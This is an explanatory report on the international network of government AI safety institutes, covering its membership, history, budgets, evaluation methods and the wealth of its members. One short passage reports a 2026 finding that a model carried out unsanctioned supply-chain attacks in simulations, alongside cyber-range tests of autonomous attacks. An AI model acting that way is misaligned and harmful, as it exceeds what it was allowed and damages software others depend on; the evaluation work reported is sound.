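# The international network of AI safety institutes: which countries belong, and why almost all are rich

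## What an AI safety institute does, and what the Network is

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) is a group of government bodies that study and test advanced AI systems. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on the Seoul Statement that governments had issued at a summit six months earlier. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenya is the only member that is not a high-income country.

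The Network's members compare methods, run some tests together and publish advice. The Network makes no rules and has no power over companies. What a country gains by belonging therefore depends a good deal on what the individual institutes can do.

### The work of an institute

An AI safety institute is a government body, or an office with a government mandate, that studies and tests advanced AI systems. Some have other names. The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, does this work.

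Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three as technical bodies inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Such an institute can investigate and report what it finds, but it cannot fine a developer or keep a model off the market.

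An AI safety institute learns mostly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, how safely it behaves or how it can fail. Its other work builds on these tests. Institutes do research, much of it on how to test better. UK AISI, for example, wrote a testing framework called Inspect and released it as open-source software. Institutes also write guidance, such as the American institute's July 2024 draft on how developers can guard powerful models against misuse and theft, and sign agreements with one another to share methods and information.

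An institute can do this job with tests that others design. Japan's institute announced early on that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use its partners' evaluations. Araujo and colleagues expected Britain and the United States to work "upstream", on designing tests, and Japan to work downstream.

They also collected complaints about the model. Some analysts thought that the institutes duplicated existing standards bodies or stood too close to industry. Others thought they were too specialised and paid too little attention to fairness and bias or to their own country's innovation and competitiveness. Araujo and colleagues suggested that institutes that also took an interest in AI's benefits might appeal to more countries, particularly developing ones.

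### One evaluation, from the choice of risk to the published result

UK AISI has tested frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A cyber test from 2026 is a good example because the institute has publicly described most of its steps.

The first step is to choose a risk, which here was that a model could carry out a cyberattack on its own. The Network's members treat this step as basic. They completed their first best-practice guidance in July 2026, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its contents, starting with the need to define an evaluation's purpose and choose a test that fits it.

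Experts then build the test. UK AISI uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks of computers, services and security holes. The builders arrange these in a chain, so the attacker has to get through one stage to reach the next. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack.

Next, staff run the model several times, in this case ten times on each range, because a language model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The Network's guidance also covers "capability elicitation", which means adjusting things like the model's instructions and tools until it performs as well as it can. Without this work, a dangerous model can seem harmless because it was given a bad prompt. The guidance also covers the settings for generating answers and the criteria for scoring them, because two institutes that differ on these cannot compare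 their results.

UK AISI found that a new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a range called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally able models that succeed a little under half the time would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time by chance. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that a model can finish "Cooling Tower" than that one of these models is better than the other.

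The institute's other cyber test, a set of 95 narrow tasks such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, makes the ranking look even less reliable. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks on average and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. The order may have reversed partly because the institute used a newer version of Mythos Preview on the ranges. But quite possibly one model is better at short tasks and the other at long attacks, in which case which one ranks as more dangerous depends on which test was built.

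Last, the institute publishes its findings and must decide how much to reveal. Canada's institute has argued, in a piece for the Network, that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold details that would help an attacker, such as cyber datasets. UK AISI published its scores along with the main weakness of the ranges, which is that they have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The scores therefore show that a model can take over a small, unguarded network, but not that it could do the same to a bank.

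Results like these go out of date quickly. UK AISI found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 9 per cent of the time at the end of 2023 and 50 per cent of the time by its trends report. By September 2026 the institute was testing GPT-6 Astra for a different risk. UK AISI (2026) found that in simulations this model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with code that other software relies on) more often than OpenAI's previous models did.

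### How institutes get access to models

Institutes can't do any of this without access to AI models, and companies own the most capable ones. Institutes mostly get access by asking the companies for it.

The clearest case is CAISI, which sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, and signs agreements with developers one at a time. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Such agreements let CAISI test models before their public release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over a version with the safeguards weakened or removed, because testers learn little about whether a model could help with an attack if it refuses to. Some testing can take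 place in classified settings, so other governments may never see the results.

The US government has since asked companies for more, but still doesn't require it. An executive order of June 2026 asks them to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The White House finished a voluntary framework for this testing in August. Officials had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

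Araujo and colleagues thought that being part of a government probably helps an institute get companies to agree, because a developer that refuses risks stricter rules later. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, an institute needs more than good staff, because a government that could never credibly regulate the developer has little to bargain with.

The EU AI Office does not have to rely on bargaining because it enforces the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The law applies to companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may evaluate a model if a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm). For these evaluations, the Commission may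 request access to the model, including its source code, and the company must provide it or face a fine.

In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out how far such access can go. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluators at work. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the company has broken the law.

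Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranked these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph also warned that the office has few people for the task and that few outside experts could evaluate a frontier model.

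The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later the office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Requesting information is a milder step than demanding access to a model, so these requests give little indication yet of how the office will use its power to evaluate models.

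### What the Network's members promised

The AI Office did not bring its legal powers into the Network with it. In the mission statement of November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes itself as a forum for technical expertise, and its members as "technical organisations". They named four areas of joint work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with the most relevant results shared among members;
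- testing, which means working towards common best practices and may include joint testing exercises, in which several members carry out one evaluation together;
- guidance, for instance on how to interpret the results of tests;
- inclusion, which concerns everyone else.

The statement is loosely worded. Members "plan" and "intend", and they qualified each of the four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement does not oblige any member to share a result or any company to accept a test. In July 2026 the members published their best-practice guidance for independent evaluators online. This voluntary guidance is typical of what such a body can produce.

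The inclusion aim is the nearest thing to a commitment that members have made to countries outside the Network. They plan to work with governments and others "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development", and to give them easy access to information and technical tools. They hope this will enable a more diverse range of actors to take part in the science and practice of AI safety. Elsewhere in the statement, they recognise the importance of cultural and linguistic diversity and say they want countries at all stages of development to share in the benefits of AI.

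The statement's inclusion paragraph does not offer membership, so a country could receive everything it does offer and never join the Network. The statement sets no conditions for joining and no procedure for admitting new members, and it gives outsiders no say in which risks the members test for.

Even so, how much the members owe depends on which part of the paragraph one takes seriously. If the commitment is to share tools, publishing guidance and free software largely meets it. The hope about capacity is much harder to meet, because a ministry that downloads Inspect still needs people who can use it, computers to run it on and a model to test, and a frontier developer is not obliged to supply the model.

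### High-income countries and the Global Majority

The World Bank decides which countries count as "high-income" by their gross national income per person, which is the total income of a country's residents, including what they earn abroad, divided by the population. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) describes the method. The Bank converts the figure to US dollars using the Atlas method, which smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates. Every 1 July it publishes a new classification based on the previous year's incomes, with thresholds adjusted for inflation.

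Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the thresholds in force until June 2027, which apply to income per person in 2025. High-income countries are above $14,375, upper-middle-income countries are between $4,636 and $14,375, lower-middle-income countries are between $1,176 and $4,635, and low-income countries are below $1,176. The income data are less precise than the thresholds. Jordan moved up a group in 2026 largely because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found that the economy was nearly 10 per cent larger than they had thought.

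Much of the debate about who governs AI uses a different category, the Global Majority. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) apply the term to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation, and where communities "have been racialized into ethnic minority groupings". The definition is based on region and history, with no income threshold.

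The two categories therefore divide the world differently, as Singapore shows. It is an Asian country and a former British colony, so it arguably belongs to the Global Majority, although it is debatable whether it is still marginalised in the sense of Okolo and Raji's definition. It is clearly a high-income country. In the World Bank's 2025 classification, BusinessWorld reported, Singapore had an income of $74,750 per person, which is more than five times the high-income threshold. Japan and South Korea, the other two Asian members, are also high-income countries, so the Network looks much more diverse in geography than in income.

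## How the Network was formed and its ten members chosen

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to build a network of AI safety institutes. Eight of those countries and the EU became founding members, but Germany and Italy did not. The tenth founding member was Kenya, which was not part of the Seoul agreement. The United States announced the full list four months after the summit.

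### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

Britain invited a wide range of governments to the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, 28 governments and the EU signed the summit's declaration. China took part, but the hosts invited its officials to only some of the meetings, as Adan, Guest and Araujo note in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

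Britain and the United States announced their institutes at Bletchley, and over the next six months several future members of the Network began making bilateral agreements. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the early ones. In April 2024 the United States signed a memorandum with Britain and opened a dialogue with the EU AI Office on evaluation tools. Britain also formed partnerships with Canada and France. None of the listed agreements involved Kenya.

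The Seoul summit in May 2024 had two sessions with different guest lists. The South Korean president and the British prime minister co-chaired the first, a virtual meeting of leaders on 21 May. They and nine others signed the Seoul Statement. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the signatories as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

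The participants at this stage were the Group of Seven (G7, the club of large, rich democracies), the EU, and three more countries from the Asia-Pacific region. Governments built the Network around the G7, whose members are all high-income, and the three countries they added were high-income too. This probably explains most of the Network's wealth.

Far more countries took part in the next day's session, which was for ministers. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Kenya signed this one, as did India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. The ministers planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets "through our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", and they wanted developing countries to join in research and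 discussions. They mentioned partnerships between institutes but not a network.

Only the leaders had done that, in a single sentence about their "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They did not define a key partner or settle what the work would be. They said cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating evaluations together, among other things.

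Seventeen countries signed the ministers' statement but not the leaders', and of these only Kenya became a founding member. The other sixteen included Israel, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland, so being rich was not enough to get a country in.

### The list of September 2024

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the Network during the Seoul summit. On 18 September 2024, she and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, invited its members to San Francisco. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) lists ten "initial members". The list matches the Seoul signatories with three exceptions.

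| Participant | Signed the Seoul Statement, May 2024 | Initial member, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Only through the EU |
| Italy | Yes | Only through the EU |
| Japan | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | No | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes |
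| United States | Yes | Yes |

The announcement gave no reason for adding Kenya or for leaving out Germany and Italy. Germany and Italy may have been left out because they had no AI safety institute. The US government expected each member to send experts from its institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", and Germany did not decide to set up an institute until 2026.

Countries did not need an institute to join, since at least two of the ten members had none. CSIS found in autumn 2024 that neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would set one up. France had a new evaluation programme, run by two of its research institutions, but had not yet named it as its institute.

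The EU's own seat may have made it easier to leave out Germany and Italy, but that can't be the whole explanation either, since France is in the EU and has its own seat. At least some people in Germany regarded the outcome as a failure. According to a position paper in the Bundestag lobby register, Germany is not part of the Network, contrary to the original plans, and has fallen behind France and Britain. The paper says Germany takes part indirectly through the AI Office, but that the office's role as a regulator puts it in an awkward position in the Network.

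Washington described the group in terms of foreign policy. In the announcement, Raimondo spoke of coordinating with "our allies and like-minded partners", a description that fits the list of members better than any technical standard does.

### San Francisco, November 2024

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted a meeting of the members on 20 and 21 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* describes a technical working meeting on synthetic content (text, images, audio and video made by AI), model testing and risk assessment. The American institute became the Network's first chair.

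Besides the ten members' staff, the hosts invited AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the Network. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke on a panel and supported mandatory testing of advanced systems, TIME reported. China was not a member, and Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, said in a recorded message that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road".

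The members presented their mission statement, the results of a first joint test, and a statement on risk assessment. They agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, iterative and reproducible. Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, including $3.8 million from the US aid agency USAID for work in the countries it supported. This was the only part of the package that the US government described as meant for countries receiving aid.

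### No published rule for joining

The Network has no published rules on how a country joins, who decides, or whether observers may attend. Neither the Seoul Statement nor the mission statement contains any. Before the San Francisco meeting, NIST announced that members would discuss "governance, structure, and meeting cadence" there, but they have not published any agreement on admission.

Adan and colleagues, writing shortly before that meeting, found no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible or for making other decisions. They thought the Network was best understood as "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity". It had no secretariat, and the British and American institutes did the organising with help from bodies such as the State Department. CSIS similarly described a group with no formal leader that worked by consensus, or by letting members opt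 in to projects, because nobody had settled on another method.

The US announcement of September 2024 is the only known act of admitting members. No public record shows how much say the other governments had in that list. Attendance at meetings seems to depend on the host. The scientists from outside governments came to San Francisco because the Americans invited them, and that invitation gave them no standing at the next meeting.

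The lack of rules makes it hard for a government to join, because it has no criteria to meet, no office to apply to, and no right to an explanation if a member objects. The lack of rules probably helped Kenya, though, because those that outside experts proposed at the time would have made its entry harder.

Adan and colleagues suggested three tiers:

- core members, with an established institute or an equivalent national body, who would vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources;
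- associate members, whose governments had only begun to work on AI safety, who would join working groups and use some resources but have no vote;
- observers, including other countries, companies, universities and international organisations, who would take part in particular projects.

Under this scheme, Kenya and possibly Australia would have started in 2024 as non-voting associates. CSIS wanted the Network to stay open to more countries but suggested that candidates might first have to show a minimum of expertise and capacity. It also thought members who contributed more should have more say, which would have put the United States and Britain in charge.

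Adan and colleagues took the word "initial" in the US announcement as a hint that more members would follow. Two years later none has.

### Paris, Vancouver and the loss of the word "safety"

Donald Trump won the US presidential election two weeks before the San Francisco meeting, and TIME reported from the meeting that the future of the American institute was unclear. The members planned to present a larger joint test at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which they had set as their first deadline. Safety had by then become a smaller part of the summits, and CSIS expected it to be one of five topics in Paris.

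That same month the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, gave it the job of developing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and helping industry write voluntary standards.

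Both governments were signalling that they wanted to protect national security without appearing to hold back the industry. The institutes' names changed more than their testing did. The British institute still studies whether models will carry out attacks unprompted, which is a safety question, and the American one still examines models before their release. The change matters more to countries mainly worried about bias or how a model treats their own people, because Britain explicitly moved its institute away from some of that work.

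The Network kept meeting through all this, including in Vancouver in mid-2025. BABL AI's *U.S. to Host Inaugural International AI Safety Institutes Meeting* (2024), a company news item with a later update, describes the Vancouver meeting only as an effort to expand collaboration.

### San Diego, December 2025

The American institute hosted the next meeting of the institutes' directors in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. The members confirmed that the Network would drop "safety" from its name, as its two leading institutes had done, in favour of "measurement, evaluation and science".

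The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the Network's "evolving priorities" and the need to keep up with the technology. MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* treats the change as one of mandate as well as name. This seems right, because the members had named four areas of work in 2024, one of them inclusion, while in December 2025 the British government described a group working on the science of measurement. It also called the members representatives of "major global economies", a description that does not fit Kenya well.

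Some of the earlier concern survived as technical advice. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points the members agreed on in San Diego. Most are about method, such as stating what an evaluation is for and giving enough detail for others to repeat it. One, which members can follow without admitting new countries to the Network, is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work better in some than in others.

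Britain also became Network Coordinator in San Diego. The British government said only that it would help shape the members' work on measurement, and UK AISI later described the role as being for 2026. The members have not published what the coordinator can decide, how they chose Britain, or how the role differs from the chair's, which the Americans had held.

The United States remained active in the Network. In its February 2026 account of the San Diego meeting, NIST wrote that the American institute had founded the Network and took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also promised to keep advocating for US interests. The British account of the meeting is about trust and shared understanding. The two governments agree on how to test a model, but they describe the Network's purpose very differently, and a country asking to join would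 have to satisfy both.

### Seoul, July 2026, and the first guidance

After the San Diego meeting, the members planned to meet at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. In July they met again in Seoul, alongside another research conference, with industry and civil society groups attending. By then they had finished their first guidance document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026).

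It covers automated evaluations, in which software scores a model's answers to multiple-choice or open-ended questions, often using a second language model as the grader. The members wrote it for third-party evaluators, who are outside the company that made the model, and for the governments and businesses that rely on them, "in the Network and outside of it".

The advice on comparing models is probably the most useful part for someone new to the work. Evaluators should always score every model by the same criteria. They should also give every model the same prompt if they want to find out how that prompt performs, but they may need to adapt it to each model if they want to know the most that each can do.

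The members also warn that automation can distort a test, because evaluators may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score. They recommend having people grade a representative sample and checking the automatic scores against the human ones.

According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. It also excludes agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools and carries out long tasks, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks are agentic, and its work on unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra concerns propensity, so the guidance would not have covered the most worrying results the institute published in 2026. The members say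 they will turn to agents next.

The members had a fair reason to start small, since new evaluators will probably begin with automated tests. But a government that follows the guidance will be running tests that somebody else designed, and it will also need money. The members recognise that third-party evaluators are often short of resources, but they leave open whether a cheaper version of an evaluation that uses less computing power counts as good practice. For poorer countries, this is one of the most important questions in the document. France's institute offered some help in a companion piece. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should first settle which decision a test will inform, then start with light tests to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

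The guidance also gives some idea of who does the Network's work. It builds mainly on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. The EU, France and Singapore wrote companion pieces, according to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which is Canada's contribution to the series. Australia says it contributed through its AI Safety Institute, which did not exist when the Network began. Kenya is listed as a member at the front of the document but wrote no companion piece. Japan and South Korea wrote none either, so this alone is weak evidence that Kenya plays a smaller part.

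### Membership since July 2026

No government appears to have joined or left since the Seoul meeting. The most recent official mention of the Network is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which heads of state and government and AI companies signed on 9 November. The signatories recognised that the Network could help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions", but did not ask it to admit any of those countries.

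Nine governments signed the declaration on AI safety and security: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Four belong to the Network. The United States and China did not sign, though the declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Sierra Leone's signature shows that a low-income African state can join a new AI safety agreement alongside several of the Network's leading members. But a declaration is easier to open to more countries than the Network is, because signing one requires no laboratory or testing staff.

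Germany is the most likely next member. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish an AI safety institute, and the government formally announced it on 31 August. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes an institute that is "virtual" for now and draws on staff at the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network regulator. It will test and advise but not regulate. Joint statements with Britain and France indicate that Germany intends the institute to join the Network. If it does, Germany, a rich G7 member that signed the Seoul Statement in 2024, will be the first country to join since the Network was founded.

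## Where the institutes are: members by income, region and budget

If Germany joins the Network, the number of members will rise from ten to eleven, but the population it covers will stay the same because the EU's seat already includes Germany. The Network covers about a seventh of the world's people and more than half of the world's economic output, but only one country that is not rich.

### The ten institutes and their budgets

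The most complete comparison of budgets and staff dates from autumn 2024, so the table's budget and staff columns show what governments had disclosed by then. The table draws on overviews by CSIS, Araujo and colleagues, and the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (*The global AI safety institute network, explained*). A dash marks a missing figure.

| Member | Institute or equivalent body | Parent organisation | Start | Budget | Staff | Income group |
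|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | After 2024 | No institute in 2024 | — | High |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Announced April 2024 | C$50 million for 2024–2029 | — | High |
| European Union | AI Office | European Commission (DG Connect) | 2024 | €46.5 million to set up the whole office | About 50 expected in the safety unit | High (all 27 states) |
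| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Two research bodies, Inria and LNE, ran the 2024 programme | 2024, as an evaluation programme | Undisclosed | — | High |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | Undisclosed | — | High |
| Kenya | None announced by late 2024 | — | — | — | — | Lower-middle |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Infocomm Media Development Authority | 2022; AI safety institute since May 2024 | S$50 million set-up grant in 2022 | — | High |
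| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Announced May 2024 | Undisclosed | — | High |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023 | About £50 million a year | Dozens of researchers | High |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | November 2023 | $10 million for 2024/25 | About a dozen | High |

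The three overviews are only partly independent. Araujo and colleagues took nearly all their funding figures from the think tank's work, so agreement between those two is little evidence that the figures are correct. CSIS also talked to officials, and its figure for Britain differs.

The difference matters because Britain is the biggest spender. The fuller account, by the Centre for Future Generations, describes £100 million as an initial investment, with a further promise to keep yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. That fits much better with the £50 million a year (about $65 million) that CSIS heard from its sources. The other two overviews list Britain's funding as £100 million until 2030, which would average roughly £14 million a year, close to what other institutes get.

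On the higher figure, Britain was spending more than six times as much as the United States. Canada's funding averages C$10 million a year (a little over US$7 million), about a ninth of the British budget. The US government had requested another $47.7 million for its institute and related work in 2025, but Congress decides this funding each year, so the request did not guarantee the money.

The sums for the EU and Singapore are harder to compare because both paid to set up an organisation. The EU's €46.5 million also covered the AI Office's work as a regulator. It is unclear how much of Singapore's 2022 grant was left when its Digital Trust Centre became an AI safety institute.

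Even the more established institutes were small, with about 20 to 30 people each, most of them technical experts, according to CSIS. At that size, a few good hires can change what an institute is able to do. The Centre for Future Generations found that the British institute, within 81 days of its founding, had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier AI companies. The EU AI Office still had no chief scientist or head of its safety unit more than 104 days after its launch.

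This seems to affect access to models as well. Some AI companies told the think tank that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was the first. This is an anecdote from unnamed companies, but we would expect it when testing depends on a developer's consent.

How fast an institute gets started depends on more than money. Britain, the United States and Japan built new bodies, while the EU and Singapore gave the job to existing ones. The Centre for Future Generations thought new bodies were generally quicker, but Singapore is an exception. It had already red-teamed a frontier model (attacked it on purpose to find its weaknesses) by September 2024. Singapore's example is probably more useful than Britain's to a government with little money, because a university centre or a standards agency already has a building, a payroll and some engineers.

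### Thirty-four rich states and Kenya

Nine of the network's ten members are high-income. The share is even higher if each EU country is counted separately. The EU has 27 countries, including France, which also has its own seat in the network. Adding Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States brings the total to 35 countries.

Of the 35 states, 34 (97 per cent) are high-income, and Kenya is the exception. The World Bank classed all 27 EU countries, including Bulgaria and Romania, as high-income in its list for the year to June 2026. In its July 2026 update, it moved no country down, and Kenya was not among the six that moved up.

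For comparison, 87 of the 218 economies on the World Bank's list (40 per cent) are high-income. Excluding Taiwan and territories such as Guam and Greenland leaves 64 high-income states, and the Network covers 34 of them. It covers one of the 131 economies that are not high-income.

That leaves 30 high-income states outside the network. Fourteen of them, such as Monaco and Nauru, have fewer than a million people and would not be expected to run a laboratory for testing AI. The other sixteen are Bahrain, Chile, Costa Rica, Israel, Kuwait, New Zealand, Norway, Oman, Panama, Qatar, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and Uruguay.

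### A seventh of the people and more than half of the output

The next table shows the members' share of world population and output. The population figures come from Worldometer, which uses United Nations estimates for 2026. Output is gross domestic product (GDP) for 2025 in current US dollars, from World Bank data. The world total comes from *Gross Domestic Product for World* on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, and the EU total comes from Trading Economics' *European Union* page. The subtotals use unrounded figures.

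| | Population, 2026 (millions) | Output, 2025 (trillions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, including France | 447.9 | 21.24 |
| United States | 349.0 | 30.77 |
| Japan | 122.4 | 4.44 |
| United Kingdom | 69.9 | 4.00 |
| South Korea | 51.6 | 1.87 |
| Canada | 40.5 | 2.32 |
| Australia | 27.2 | 1.80 |
| Singapore | 5.9 | 0.60 |
| **Members without Kenya** | **1,114.5** | **67.05** |
| Kenya | 58.6 | 0.14 |
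| **All members** | **1,173.1** | **67.18** |
| World | 8,300 | 118.35 |

The members have 13.4 per cent of the world's people without Kenya (1,114.5 million of 8,300 million) and 14.1 per cent with it (1,173.1 million). Using the World Bank's slightly lower world total for 2025, from FRED's *Population, Total for World*, would raise both shares by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The members produce 56.7 per cent of world output without Kenya (67.05 ÷ 118.35) and 56.8 per cent with it (67.18 ÷ 118.35). Kenya has 5 per cent of the member countries' population and 0.2 per cent of their output. Output per person in the member countries is roughly eight times that of the rest of the world.

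These output figures use market exchange rates. Adjusting for local prices would make poorer economies look larger and lower the members' share. Market rates are still the better guide to who can pay for computers and AI researchers, since both have close to a world price.

India and China each have more people than all ten members combined, so the Network could not greatly increase its share of the world's population without adding at least one of them or many other countries. If Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria all joined, that share would rise from 14 to 22 per cent, but the Network's share of world output would rise only from 57 to 60 per cent.

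Which share matters more depends on what the Network is for. If the aim is for the governments with the most money and computing power to agree on how to test a model, 57 per cent of world output is a fairly strong start, though China's absence leaves a very large gap. If the tests are meant to show how models behave for the people who use them, countries with a seventh of those people are a poor sample.

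### Regions with no member

The Asia-Pacific region has four members (Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea), Europe has three (the EU, France and the United Kingdom), North America has two (Canada and the United States), and Africa has one (Kenya). Latin America, South Asia and the Middle East have none.

The Network looks fairly balanced on this count, with Asia and the Pacific ahead of Europe. By states it is mostly European: the 27 EU countries and Britain make up 28 of the 35. (The World Bank actually puts Malta in its Middle East and North Africa region, so on the Bank's map the Network does reach that region, by way of an EU member state.)

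South Asia is the biggest gap in the network's membership. Including Pakistan, it has almost two billion people, nearly a quarter of the world's population. The largest countries in Latin America are Brazil, with 214 million people, and Mexico, with 133 million. In Africa, Nigeria has about four times as many people as Kenya, and Ethiopia has more than twice as many.

Poverty can't account for all of these gaps. Chile and Uruguay are high-income countries, and so are Israel and all six Gulf monarchies.

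Seats also represent very different numbers of governments. The European Commission has the only regional seat. It represents 27 countries, most of which have no AI safety institute, while Kenya represents only itself. *Safer together*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy website, suggested the EU's seat as a model for groups of countries that want a say but don't plan to set up their own institutes.

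### Institutes outside the Network

In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or something similar: Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore and the United States. All seven were on the Network's initial list, along with three countries that did not yet have an institute but might get one.

That description is no longer accurate. By late 2026, at least three countries without a seat of their own had set up or begun setting up a comparable body. Germany, for example, announced its institute in August 2026. India and China, the two largest countries outside the Network, also have bodies that do some of this work.

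The exact number depends on how much government involvement one requires. In 2024, some analysts already counted the Chinese AI Safety Network as China's equivalent of an institute. Araujo and colleagues did not, because they found few government links and couldn't tell whether the group's projects went beyond what its participants would have done anyway. A strict reading of the same test would also raise questions about Australia and Kenya, which were early members of the international network but had no institute.

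### Does wealth explain who belongs?

This can be tested on the seventeen countries that signed only the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit, because they differed a lot in income but their governments were all interested enough in AI safety to send a minister.

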